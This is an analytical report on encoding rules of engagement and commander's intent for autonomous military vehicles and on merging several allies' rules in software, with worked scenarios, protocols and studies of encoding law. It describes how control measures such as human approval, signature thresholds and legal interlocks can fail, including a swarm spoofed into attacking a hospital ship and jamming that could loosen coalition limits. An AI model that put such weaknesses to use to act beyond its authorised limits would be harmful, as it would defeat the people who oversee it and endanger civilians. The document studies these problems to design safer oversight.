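Brutzman and colleagues write that the ontology can also prove that some run of the mission might achieve its goals, and that the vehicle will not break a constraint in any run. The second proof depends on canIdentify, because a vehicle that always recognises an approaching violation and always has an exit will leave the goal before the violation happens.

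However, the planner enters canIdentify as a fact, and the proof does not test whether it is true. It also treats recognition as all or nothing, although real sensors miss some violations. If a vehicle recognises 95% of approaching violations and encounters 20 independent ones, it has only a 36% chance of recognising them all (0.95²⁰), yet its mission would still count as free of violations under the proof. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the vehicle can identify violations. They also leave the meaning of each constraint and the conditions for a goal's success outside the model, in text and diagrams that developers and commanders must interpret.

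The hospital-ship scenario shows what can happen when the sensors are wrong. An enemy secretly attaches transmitters to the ship that make it look like a threat. In one version of the mission, a swarm of defending robots detects signals above the set threshold, moves towards them and attacks its own side's hospital ship, even though every transition in the graph is valid. A second version adds a step to identify the ship and a request for human confirmation, and the swarm holds its fire. These steps are an improvement, but they work only if the identification is right or the person notices that it is wrong.

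The ontology language has also caused problems. The team uses OWL, a standard language for describing data on the web, where a missing fact usually means that nobody has published it yet. If a planner forgets to give a mission a first goal, the reasoner may infer that one exists but has no name. OWL also allows one thing to have several names, so if a planner enters two first goals where the rules allow one, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal. The Naval Postgraduate School has proposed a definition that would make the reasoner report an inconsistency if the two goals are distinct. Brutzman and colleagues are also considering SHACL, another web standard, which checks whether data has the required form.

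The central rule poses a more serious difficulty. Brutzman marks both halves of it "Cannot be expressed in DL", meaning description logic, the kind of logic on which OWL is based. Separate software could check the rule, but the three mission queries on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* site only list each goal's exits, find the first goal, and find goals that can lead back to themselves. The site lists checks for a mission's necessary ethical constraints as future work.

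The team used to ban loops because a vehicle could repeat one forever, but now permits them if the planner adds time limits. The piracy diagrams have time limits, but the version for the reasoner has loops with no time limits.

Public testing is also limited. Phoenix and Aries worked at sea, but neither had ethical constraints in its software. As of August 2020, the team had run the sailor-overboard mission with all three exits only in an interactive simulation. The next month, Brutzman listed field experiments as future work. The 2022 paper claims "tested operational maturity" for the framework, but that description fits the older software better than the constraint exits.

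### How a vehicle can meet every goal and defeat the purpose

In the diagrams, the purpose of the counterattack is to make the pirates withdraw. Suppose the commander adds that the merchant crew must stay safe and free until a frigate arrives in two hours. Three pirate boats approach, each with four armed men aboard. The vehicle classifies the boats as hostile, a human commander approves, and the vehicle broadcasts its warnings. When the pirates start shooting at the merchant ship, the vehicle counterattacks from beyond rifle range and disables all three engines without killing anyone.

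| Goal or constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| Find and track the merchant ship | Met |
| Obtain human approval of the classifications | Met |
| Warn the pirates before attacking | Met |
| Stay beyond small-arms range | Met |
| Disable the boats attacking the ship | Met |
| Use no more force than necessary to stop the boats | Met |

The pirates now have no way to withdraw. Their boats are drifting 200 metres from the merchant ship, the only vessel nearby with a working engine. They paddle across, climb aboard and take the crew hostage. The vehicle has done everything on the list and increased the risk of the outcome the commander most wanted to prevent.

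A planner could add a rule to leave one boat able to move. But if the pirates had already boarded the ship, that boat would let them take their hostages ashore, and disabling it might be the right decision. An officer who knew that the purpose was to keep the crew safe and free could reach both answers without a rule for either. The published mission also doesn't provide for surrender. Men in a drifting boat who raise their hands are not retreating, so the answer to the mission's "Pirates retreat?" check is still no.

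### Minimum outcomes and automatic tasking

A commander can also state intent by setting minimum values for the outcomes they want, as in the model by Zurek and colleagues. Here the commander might require at least a 90% chance that the crew stays free. If the software estimated a 60% chance after disabling all three boats and a 95% chance after leaving one able to flee, it would reject disabling all three. Unlike the graph, this method lets the machine choose any route to the result.

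It would catch the mistake only if the software had predicted that stranded pirates might board the ship. If the engineer who built the model had not thought of this, the wrong plan would get a high score. Minimum values also don't help when every option falls short. If the best available plan offers a 70% chance, the commander would probably still prefer it to doing nothing, but a strict minimum rules it out. A combination might work better, in which each goal has a desired outcome and the graph specifies what to do if no option can achieve it.

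Newer military software, such as Lattice from the American defence company Anduril, automatically breaks an operator's goal into tasks. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), Lattice does this for a team of unmanned systems directed by one operator, but its AI only proposes actions and does not authorise or carry out lethal force by itself. If the operator asked it to watch a harbour with two entrances, for instance, it might assign one drone to each and keep a third in reserve.

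Public flight tests have shown that Lattice can fly an aircraft and hand control to another company's software in mid-air. The tests did not measure whether the tasks Lattice created served the operator's purpose. The account of how it handles intent and how clearly it explains its recommendations appears to rest on Anduril's description of its own product. The Lieber Institute article does not explain how Lattice divides a goal, whether each drone receives the reason for its task, or what happens when a task fails.

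The article also calls the design "human-on-the-loop", which usually means a machine acts unless its supervisor intervenes, rather than proposing actions and waiting for approval. Lattice may use one arrangement for movement and another for weapons, but an ally would need to see the tasks and know which arrangement applies to each. An operator who approves "disable the three boats" without seeing how it relates to "keep the crew safe" could repeat the error in the graph.

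### Whether to refuse, ask or stop

Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already resolved any competing ethical priorities. When it has not, the right response depends on how the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (ROE) conflict.

If the intent calls for something that the ROE forbid, the machine should refuse and report the conflict. Suppose the ROE allow the vehicle to fire only in defence of its own nation's forces, and the pirates start to board a foreign ship. Firing would serve the commander's purpose, but only the proper authority can loosen the rule. An officer might break it to save the crew and be held responsible afterwards. Because a machine cannot be held responsible, intent should never widen its permissions, even though people will sometimes die whom a bolder captain would have saved.

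When the ROE allow an attack that seems to defeat the commander's purpose, the machine should hold its fire and ask for guidance. To do this, it must first detect the conflict, which the piracy graph could not do.

Stopping can be unsafe. A vehicle that halts in a shipping lane may cause a collision, and one that leaves the merchant ship removes the crew's only protection. The plan therefore has to define "stop" for each stage of the mission. During the counterattack, "stop" could mean that the vehicle ceases fire but keeps tracking the ship and sending reports.

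### When communications fail

A machine that has lost contact cannot get human guidance. The published piracy mission has no single rule for lost contact, so the result depends on when the link fails.

| When the link fails | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| It has lost the merchant ship and needs guidance | Goes to its recovery point |
| It is waiting for approval of its classifications | Returns to tracking, or goes to its recovery point |
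| A human has approved the classifications and the pirates then attack | Counterattacks |
| It is already counterattacking and its reports do not get through | Continues the mission |

The second row has two results because the mission does not define how to handle a missing reply. If the software reports it as a failure, the vehicle goes back to tracking the merchant ship. If the software treats the reply as overdue and uses the exception exit, the vehicle leaves. A programmer who had never spoken to the commander could decide whether the crew keeps its escort by choosing between the two codes.

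The third row follows from the project's view that people may authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance. Advance approval makes sense for a vehicle that may be out of contact for hours, but in this mission the approval never expires, so the vehicle can watch the boats indefinitely and then attack based on the original classifications. By then, the pirates might have left and a coastguard crew might have taken over one of their boats. A safer mission would require new approval after a set time, or whenever the vehicle lost sight of a boat. Armies that delegate less would probably want a shorter limit.

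Allies would also have to agree on whose approval counts. If a Dutch officer must approve the classifications and the link to the Dutch ship fails, the vehicle may still be in contact with an American ship. The allies have to specify in the mission whether an American officer may decide instead, and under which nation's rules.

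## Combining several nations' rules in one operation

Allies who share autonomous systems have to settle whose rules govern each action. They can apply the strictest rule that any member holds, follow the rules of the nation that owns the system or the nation that gives the order, or require several nations to approve jointly. Each method would take only a few lines of code, but they can lead to different decisions about the same action.

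Human staffs usually combine shared rules with national ones. Under one multinational task force's annex on rules of engagement, from the early 2000s, member nations should write uniform rules if possible. Otherwise, they should agree on as much as they can and refer the rest to a higher commander. A nation may define self-defence more narrowly than the shared rules do, and only its own authorities can let its forces defend another country's forces. The multinational division in Baghdad had a similar arrangement in 2005. According to the order quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, coalition forces could set stricter rules under their national caveats, and staffs would deal with conflicting rules case by case.

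American forces under multinational command follow the multinational ROE for the mission if the defence secretary orders it, but they keep their own right of self-defence. They refer any apparent inconsistency between that right and the multinational ROE up the American chain of command. An autonomous vessel under missile attack can't wait for a reply, so such inconsistencies have to be resolved before it sails. DARPA's CODORD programme aims to handle such differences between allies in software.

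### Three navies in a strait

Suppose three invented countries, Arvia, Belmark and Corland, use autonomous vessels to escort merchant ships through a strait. Each country has set an authority tier. Tier 1 covers defensive interception, tier 2 adds attacks that a person supervises and can stop, and tier 3 adds attacks that the system starts by itself within agreed ROE. Each country also lists what its own vessels may do without a person approving each shot.

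| Action | Arvia (tier 3) | Belmark (tier 2) | Corland (tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile aimed at one of its own ships | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shoot down a missile aimed at a partner's ship | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stop an uncrewed boat packed with explosives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop a crewed boat that shows hostile intent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strike a coastal radar on an approved list | Yes | No | No |

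Software that applies the strictest rule can compare either the nations' tiers or their lists. The lowest tier is 1. The lists share two actions: defending one's own ships against missiles and stopping explosive boats.

The two calculations give different results for a missile aimed at a partner's ship. Shooting it down is defensive interception, so tier 1 allows it, but Corland's law lets its forces defend only Corland's own ships. A cap based on tiers alone would therefore permit an interception that Corland's law forbids.

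Suppose a vessel owned by Belmark is taking orders from an Arvian commander. The next table shows what the vessel would do under each method. The strictest-rule column uses the lists. The last column assumes that an action needs two of three signatures and that each nation signs whatever its own list allows.

| Event | Strictest rule | Owner's rules | Order-giver's rules | Two of three sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
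| Missile heading for a Corland frigate | Holds fire | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Uncrewed explosive boat | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Crewed boat showing hostile intent | Holds fire | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Listed coastal radar | Holds fire | Holds fire | Fires | Holds fire |

Having each vessel follow its owner country's rules is the easiest method to build, because each country can load and check the rules on its own vessels before they join the others. But vessels in the same formation then react differently to the same event. Independent researcher Burak Oktenli warns in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) that an adversary could design provocations that one ally's systems would answer and another's would not, and could learn the allies' rules from the pattern of responses.

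Applying the order-giver's rules is simpler for the commander, who has to know only one set. But the Arvian commander could then use Belmark's vessel to strike the radar, which Belmark forbids. Belmark might still be responsible for the strike, much as the Netherlands remained responsible for its troops under British operational control in Iraq.

Computer scientists have long faced the same choices when several policies govern one file or database. *On attribute-based usage control policy ratification for cooperative computing context* (2013) lists the usual ways to combine them: let refusals override permissions, let permissions override refusals, follow the majority, or require every rule to agree. Refusal is normally the cautious choice for files, since a user who needs access can ask an administrator, but in the strait a refusal might result in the loss of a frigate and its crew.

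### What the strictest rule does well

Applying the strictest rule keeps every country's forces within that country's own limits. Adding a fourth navy can only shorten the shared list of permitted actions or leave it unchanged, so no country gains permissions by joining a more permissive partner. The result doesn't depend on the order in which allies join, and software can recalculate it instantly when a member joins, leaves or changes its rules.

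*Common Representation of Information Flows for Dynamic Coalitions* (2010), which deals with information-sharing rules, shows how a coalition could include a similar safeguard in its merging procedure. In its example, partners may merge conflicting policies only if the conflicts are of a specified kind. Otherwise, the combined policy must not create permissions beyond those in one partner's original policy. The strictest rule passes that test for every partner. The two-of-three vote fails it for Corland, because the coalition would fire in two cases that Corland's list rules out.

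The method is also familiar to governments that use national caveats. A minister asked to send ships can promise parliament that no ally's rules will loosen the country's own.

### When one country's duty is another's prohibition

Corland adopted its ban to keep its own forces out of other countries' fights. Once the software merges the lists, the ban also stops Belmark's vessel from protecting the Corland frigate from the missile, which nobody in Corland intended.

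The flaw arises because the shared list turns Corland's rule, "Corland's forces may not defend partners", into "nobody may defend partners". An encoding that records whom each rule binds would let Belmark's vessel fire and prevent Corland's from doing so.

That repair does not help if the missile is heading for an Arvian ship and only a Corland vessel is close enough to stop it. Suppose Corland has also signed a treaty obliging it to help defend Arvia. The treaty then requires Corland's vessel to stop the missile, but its ROE prohibit it from doing so. The strictest-rule method cannot resolve the conflict because it only compares permissions.

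"Strictest" is ambiguous when rules impose duties, because the country with the most demanding obligations is the one that has to fire. A merged encoding that removed self-defence would also contradict the Joint Chiefs of Staff standing rules, which oblige American commanders to defend their units. No formula can settle such a clash, so Corland's government has to decide before the ships sail. If it keeps the ban, the Arvian captain needs to know that the nearest vessel will not help.

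### When nothing is left, or the words only seem to match

The shared list can also be empty. Suppose all three countries allow missile defence only for their own ships, and an engineer records each permission by ship. Arvia's list contains the Arvian destroyer, Belmark's contains the Belmark patrol ship and Corland's contains the frigate. The lists have no entry in common, so the merged rules don't allow any ship to be defended, although all three governments agree that each country may defend its own. Recording the permission as "own ships" fixes this.

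A real disagreement is harder to fix. If Belmark allowed automatic fire only at boats and Corland only at missiles, both might describe their position as tier 1, but there would be no target at which both allowed automatic fire. Neither country would be stricter than the other, so the meaning of "the lowest tier" would be unclear. A tier system always gives an answer only because it is built on the assumption that every country's permissions can be ranked on the same scale.

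Matching words can mislead in the opposite direction. If Corland leaves the operation, Arvia and Belmark both permit fire at a crewed boat that shows hostile intent. But they may define hostile intent differently, as American and NATO rules have done. A strict merge has to include both definitions, and it has to combine them differently for permissions and protections:

```
may fire      only if   Arvia's condition is met   AND   Belmark's condition is met
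is protected  if        Arvia's condition is met   OR    Belmark's condition is met
```

If Arvia counts a white flag as surrender and Belmark does not, the second line protects a person who raises one. If an engineer wrote AND in both lines, the system would protect only the people whom every ally protects.

Allies with identical rules and definitions can still disagree about the facts. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two loitering munitions from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents anyone from resolving the disagreement. A coalition could let a single "friendly" report stop the attack, which would reduce friendly fire but also let one faulty classifier block every strike. CNAS recommends standards for how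 autonomous systems behave around each other, but it wrote them for the American services, which, unlike coalition members, share a government.

### The Coalition Authority Interoperability Protocol

The most detailed public design for merging national limits is the Coalition Authority Interoperability Protocol of July 2026, described in Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*. The protocol would work on top of existing standards such as NATO's STANAG 4586, which lets one country's ground station control another's drone but does not record who may authorise the drone to use force.

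Each nation writes a machine-readable profile that lists its authority tiers, what each tier permits, the thresholds between them and their legal basis. Software compares the profiles in pairs to find equivalent tiers, then sets a cap at the most conservative tier that every participant accepts. It recalculates the cap when a nation joins, leaves or amends its profile, or when the mission changes from a patrol to open fighting. Different parts of the force can have different caps, so a limit that concerns logistics need not hold back a missile-defence group.

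Orders then need cryptographic signatures, which each nation's own secure hardware produces. The allies negotiate how many signatures each kind of action needs. One might be enough to intercept an incoming missile. An attack on an approved category of target might need signatures from a majority of the nations, and an attack on any other target might need signatures from all of them.

For accountability, each nation keeps a secret log and publishes a hash of the relevant entries at each handover or order. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and changing the record changes the code. An agreed body could confirm, without reading the entries, that they existed before the attack and that nobody altered them afterwards. It could not tell from the hash whether the entries were true or the attack lawful.

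In the strait, the cap would be tier 1, and Arvia's signature alone would let Belmark's vessel shoot down the missile heading for the frigate. This is a better result than the strictest list gave. But the same settings would also let a Corland vessel defend an Arvian ship, which Corland forbids, unless Corland's profile recorded that restriction separately from the tier.

Geopolitical Monitor applies the protocol to AUKUS, the partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, and to a patrol by American, Japanese, Indian and Australian vessels. Both are worked examples, and Geopolitical Monitor reports no simulation or exercise.

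The profiles raise a secrecy problem too. Oktenli's Global Security Review article also calls for allies to publish standard profiles, but it warns that visibly different national rules give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates", and public profiles would reveal those differences. Profiles that only allies could read would be safer, though governments that classify their ROE may hesitate to share even those.

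### How a vote fits with a veto

A cap at the lowest tier gives every member a veto, yet an attack can go ahead with signatures from only some members. These rules are compatible if they apply at different stages. Before the mission, the cap limits the coalition to the kinds of action that no member has excluded. During the mission, the signatures authorise particular attacks of those kinds.

Other members can therefore outvote a nation on a particular target. Suppose Belmark and Corland agree to allow strikes on listed radars. Corland then learns that refugees are sheltering beside one of them and refuses to sign the strike order. Arvia and Belmark sign, and two signatures out of three make the order valid. Geopolitical Monitor states that the coalition's authority never exceeds what its most conservative member permits "for a given action", but that would be untrue of this strike unless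 Corland's refusal also lowered the cap.

Human coalitions handle this with the red card, which lets a nation keep its own forces out of an operation. Corland could use it to stay out of the radar strike, but not to stop Arvia from striking alone. The protocol could give nations the same right by requiring a signature from every nation whose sensor, software or weapon would be used, in addition to the agreed number of signatures.

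By default, the four-nation patrol requires two of four signatures for attacks on approved maritime targets. But if Japan or India accepted only defensive interception, the cap would already rule out autonomous attacks on those targets, leaving none to authorise by signature.

Requiring only two of four signatures also creates a risk if jamming splits the patrol into two pairs. Each pair could authorise attacks without knowing what the other had ordered, and one might order a strike in waters where the other had just sent its vessels. Two separate groups can both reach the threshold whenever it is no more than half the membership, so a coalition of four would need at least three signatures to prevent this.

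### What jamming does to the coalition's authority

The protocol treats lost contact as normal at sea. When the allies cannot reach a member to confirm a shared action, their authority for that action shrinks immediately and returns only after new authorisation. This prevents a vessel from attacking on an approval that its allies may have withdrawn.

Requiring signatures from several nations also lets an enemy disarm the coalition by jamming its links. Suppose each of three nations is reachable 90% of the time and the links fail independently. All three are then available 73% of the time (0.9³), and at least two are available 97% of the time. If jamming cuts each link's availability to 50%, these figures fall to 12.5% and 50%. Real jamming would probably hit several links at once, so the allies could lose their authority to fire just as an enemy attack began. Allowing a single signature for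 missile defence limits the danger, but coalition attacks that need two or three signatures would still stop.

A careless implementation could make jamming *loosen* the rules. If the software treats a nation it cannot reach as having left, it will calculate the cap from the remaining members. Losing contact with Corland would then raise the cap in the strait from tier 1 to tier 2, giving an enemy who wanted to provoke an incident a reason to jam the most cautious ally. The protocol lets authority grow only on positive evidence, which should prevent this if engineers keep an unreachable member's limits in force until it formally withdraws.

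### AULA and Policy Cards

The November 2026 Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is a design for AI systems in general, with a section on defence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose in *Law at the Speed of AI* that each state register its systems and attach their ROE, mission plan and commander's intent as machine-readable clauses. A software guard called the "legal interlock" checks each proposed action against these clauses, then allows it, denies it or refers it to a named officer.

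A "relationship contract" between allies records each state's caveats, and the guards on both sides run the same version of it. If Corland supplied a radar's position on condition that nobody use it for a strike, the guard on Belmark's vessel would deny such a strike. Allies could use the contract to set conditions that protect them from assisting an attack they consider unlawful.

A comparison of the guards' records also detects whether both sides applied the same version, but the action doesn't wait for the result. If Belmark's guard was running an old version of Corland's caveats, the allies might find out only after the vessel had fired. For the most serious actions, Blycha and colleagues offer a stronger safeguard, the "conjunction clause". Each designated officer's guard holds a share of a cryptographic credential and releases that share only if its own check allows the action. The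 action cannot proceed until the required number of guards, at least two and possibly all, have released their shares.

AULA enforces whatever the allies put in the contract, so they still have to agree on how to reconcile their rules. They also have to choose whose server decides the cases that a guard passes on. Blycha and colleagues compare this to choosing the law that governs a contract, and they leave open how to make the choice neutral between countries.

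The researchers are running a supercomputer simulation that compares the harm AI agents cause with and without AULA. They have not yet reported results, written a formal specification, or measured how much delay the guards add. They plan to cover lethal autonomous weapons in a later paper, and they leave judgments about distinction and proportionality to commanders and legal officers.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) defines a simpler format, a file that contains an AI agent's rules and travels with the agent. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, an object, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. An example card for a coalition drone-planning assistant denies autonomous attacks and requires escalation before anyone designates a target.

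The published checks concern the form of a card. For instance, a validator confirms that the required fields are present, the dates are in order and each rule has a permitted effect. None of the listed checks compares two nations' cards, and Mavračić leaves layering the rules of several jurisdictions to future work.

Even the rules on one card can overlap or leave gaps. In the selected rules from a banking example, a small, low-risk payment with a location mismatch meets the conditions for both "allow" and "require escalation", while a low-risk payment of £3,000 to a known recipient meets none of the conditions shown. The format can record which rule takes priority when several apply, but these rules do not include that information. Combining two countries' cards would produce many more overlaps.

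A later company article by Mavračić in *Boundary Crossing* illustrates how the cards might work in a coalition. Three drones share one picture of a coastline, and each follows its own country's ROE. One drone detects a possible target near a jurisdictional boundary 47 seconds after receiving new rules. Its card blocks the strike, locks the weapon and alerts the commander, while the other drones carry on under their own cards.

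This example illustrates following the owner and has the same weakness. If the second drone's card allows the strike, that drone could attack the target the first one found. Both drones would have obeyed their cards, but the first drone's country would have helped with an attack it had forbidden its own drone to make.

Systems also have to preserve machine-readable caveats when they pass information to each other. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical coalition in which national AI systems report to a coordinating system in ordinary language. Corland's system might report that a radar is active and that its data is not for use in strikes. If the coordinating system shortened this to "radar active", the caveat would be lost before any guard or card could apply it.

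### Which country a mixed system belongs to

Several of these methods assume that a system has a nationality. The AUKUS navies have already weakened that assumption. According to Oktenli, their exercises have shown that each can control the others' autonomous vessels. In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, the US Air Force's headquarters staff asks for research on what legally defines an autonomous system's nationality. Mosaic warfare is a way of fighting in which allies rapidly recombine sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

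An uncrewed ship's nationality can be hard to establish even when one country owns it. Lars Okmark, a US naval officer, argues in a 2025 thesis summarised by Air University that the law of the sea gives no clear way to do so. Under the UN convention, a ship should be "properly manned" and have a master. Okmark fears that other states could mistake an uncrewed naval vessel's actions for unlawful aggression, and he calls for new agreements on how states register and recognise such vessels.

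A flag would not settle whose ROE apply. Suppose a Corland sensor finds a radar, Arvian software identifies it and a Belmark vessel launches the missile. The vessel's flag depends on where it is registered, but responsibility for the strike depends on what each state contributed and controlled. Arvia may control changes to the software whatever flag the vessel flies. Assigning the system a single nationality would hide the other countries' parts in the attack.

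The allies could instead ask Corland whether its data may support the attack, Arvia whether its software may select the target, and Belmark whether its vessel may fire at it. The attack goes ahead only if all three say yes. This applies the strictest rule among the nations contributing to that attack, rather than among all members of the coalition. Arvia could strike the radar with its own sensor, software and vessel, but not with Belmark's missile.

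Three countries can fill three roles in 27 ways (3³). NATO's 32 members could fill them in 32,768 ways, so software would have to work out the answer from national profiles rather than look it up in a negotiated list. Each item of data would also have to keep its label of origin.

The Coalition Authority Interoperability Protocol gives systems that allies build together a shared profile with the strictest of the builders' rules. That default is reasonable, but it offers little guidance for a vessel that one country builds and another buys. Belmark's rules should govern an Arvian-built vessel in Belmark's navy, even if Arvian engineers chose the original settings.

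Oktenli proposes that allies also adopt a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition member's systems. The procedure would need different rules for offence and defence, because letting any member stop an attack on a radar would do little harm, but a ship could be lost if any member could switch off another's missile defence.

### National restrictions on data in NATO's Maven system

NATO already enforces some national restrictions in software, but they concern data. Its Maven Smart System, built on software from the American company Palantir, connects the alliance's command systems and can run AI models from different companies, including Mistral and Meta. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and is accredited for NATO's classified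 network. NATO officers told SIGNAL Media that the alliance owns the data, controls updates and has more than 10,000 users on the system (*NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*).

A nation that shares intelligence with NATO can restrict who sees it and how they use it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's AI chief, gives the example of an image marked "not for targeting". A tag in the image's metadata keeps it out of the system's targeting workflows, so a user can't select it there by mistake. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on people to remember the restriction, although the evidence that it works comes from the project's own description.

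Restrictions on force are much harder to enforce with tags than restrictions on data. The owner of an image can decide in advance how allies may use it, and the software only has to read the tag. But a rule that allows fire only at a boat showing hostile intent depends on what the boat does later and on whose definition of hostile intent applies. Allies can also lawfully avoid a data restriction by using a second source. If Corland withholds its image of the radar from targeting, Arvia may supply another, but Arvia's permission to strike cannot lift Belmark's ban on using Belmark's missile.

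Tags also have to follow the information as it changes form. If an AI model summarizes a restricted image, the summary needs the same restriction, or the targeting staff will learn the location from it. SIGNAL Media reports that the system cryptographically binds protections to each data object, but does not explain what happens to a summary.

Hiding data can affect the use of force. Suppose the restricted image shows children entering a school beside the radar. If the tag removes the image from the targeting workflow completely, the officers planning the strike may never see the best evidence for calling it off. A separate tag could let them use the image to rule out a target but not to select one.

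## Checking that the code says what the order says

A machine that follows its encoding exactly can still break the order if the encoding misstates it. Validation checks that the encoding says what the order means, while verification checks that the system obeys the encoding. Australia's "robodebt" system shows the harm that a failure of validation can do. It automatically matched data to find people the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare, but it contained legal errors. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports that the government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts and settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion.

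### Why there is no answer key

Engineers can find some errors without knowing the right answer, as with the proportionality formula that rejected an attack for offering too much advantage. Most errors of meaning are less obvious. To find them, someone has to decide what the order means, and qualified lawyers may disagree about that.

In Australia, only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they do so only in real disputes. Witt and colleagues therefore treat any encoding as one interpretation of the law. They try to match the code as closely as possible to the meaning courts have given the text, but they do not claim that the result is legally correct.

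Courts seldom interpret rules of engagement (ROE), and legal advisers from two allied countries can interpret the same rule in opposite ways, each correct for their own country. But ROE are easier to validate than statutes in one respect, because an engineer who cannot tell what a commander meant can ask the commander. Asking works less well for rules that 32 governments approved, since some may have accepted a phrase only because they could interpret it in their own way.

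The lawyers who must approve an encoding may also be unable to read it. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on modelling Europe's data protection law, point out that legal experts need to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation.

### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

A speed limit looks easy to encode because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this by asking 52 programmers to write code that would enforce a speed limit automatically. The speeds came from a sensor in a real car, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, gives the limit as 55 miles per hour.

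Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) features a talk by researchers who compared programs written to follow the letter of the law with programs written to follow its intent. The letter-of-the-law programs issued far more speeding tickets for the same drive. Across the whole experiment, the totals ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the speed limit.

One cause, which the researchers describe in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), was that the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether an unbroken run of them counted as one. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding could be 600 offences or one. The question had hardly mattered before because police officers with speed guns do not measure continuously.

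ROE contain similar gaps. If a rule requires a warning before each attack, and a drone fires twenty rounds at three boats, the encoding has to specify whether that counts as one attack, three or twenty. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) uses a road transport regulation to show that other laws that machines can enforce are sometimes logically ambiguous too.

### Lawyers encoding the same statute

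The programmers in the speed-limit experiment were not lawyers, so their lack of legal training may explain some of the variation. Witt and colleagues tested three people with legal training who had already worked together on encoding legislation. The three used a computer language based on defeasible deontic logic.

In the first week, each person worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four sections of Australia's Copyright Act. These sections permit "fair dealing" with protected works for purposes such as research and news reporting. In the second week, the three spent two hours agreeing on the key predicates, then separately encoded three other sections. Witt and colleagues compared the results as text, then compared them again after tidying up differences in naming, tense and structure.

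*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a follow-up in Bangladesh in which two groups of four people learned a fixed procedure for turning sentences into predicates and rules. They encoded some sections of the same Act while the researchers monitored them, and other sections independently. The researchers then matched predicates and rules that had different wording but the same meaning.

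| Who encoded the law | Predicates in common | After tidying or matching | Rules in common | After tidying or matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| The same three, after agreeing key predicates | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups, independently | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Two groups, with monitoring | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Much of the difference in the first row was in wording or level of detail, so the figure does not mean that the three lawyers disagreed about 96% of the law. One person encoded "research or study" as a single predicate, while another split the same provisions into eight. The split was probably safer, because an Australian court had considered "research" and "study" separately.

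Other differences changed the law's meaning. Under one section, a person judging whether a use is fair "shall" have regard to five matters. One of the three people encoded these matters without making them obligatory. In the published extracts, only one person's rule includes all five, and the other two omit how much of the work was copied. One of those two rules still has five lines because its author split another matter in half, so a reviewer who only counted lines would have missed the omission.

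Agreeing on predicates first seems to help, but neither study measures how much, because the sections changed along with the method. In the follow-up, the researchers who monitored the groups may also have steered them towards the same answers. The high scores show that two groups can write nearly the same code, but not that the code is correct.

We can't predict from these studies how often people would disagree about ROE. The samples were tiny, everyone worked on one country's law, and many court decisions guide the interpretation of copyright law. The percentages also don't separate harmless differences from dangerous ones. But the studies show that a single encoding hides choices that another competent person would have made differently. A coalition could therefore have two people from each nation encode the same rule separately and ask a lawyer to examine only the points where they differ.

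### SLEEC rules and how to check them

Comparing two encodings does not show whether the rules within one of them fit together. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have built a language and checking tools for this purpose. They call the rules SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give this example for a firefighting drone:

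```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
    unless personNearby then GoHome
    unless temperature > 35
```

When the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm. If someone is nearby, it must fly home instead. If the air is hotter than 35°C, which suggests a fire, neither duty applies and it may keep filming. Each exception is introduced by "unless" and overrides the lines above it. Rules can also set deadlines with "within" and fallbacks with "otherwise".

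The York checker turns each pair of rules into a mathematical model and searches the possible sequences of events, second by second. It reports a conflict if it finds a point where the two rules together leave the drone with nothing it is allowed to do. For example, one rule sends the drone home within a minute when its battery is critical, and another keeps it away from home for five minutes after it sounds an alarm. The checker found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, the drone reaches its deadline 47 seconds later, when it is still forbidden to go home.

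The checker also looks for redundant rules. If one rule requires an alarm and another requires the same alarm within two seconds, the first adds nothing.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a second tool that examines all the rules together. The tool can also detect rules that prevent the system from doing its job, and harmful behaviour that no rule prevents.

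| Systems | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Too restrictive | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone (York checker) | 17 | 8 | 22 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Robot that helps people dress (York checker) | 21 | 3 | 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nine systems, including care robots and self-driving cars (Feng and colleagues) | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |

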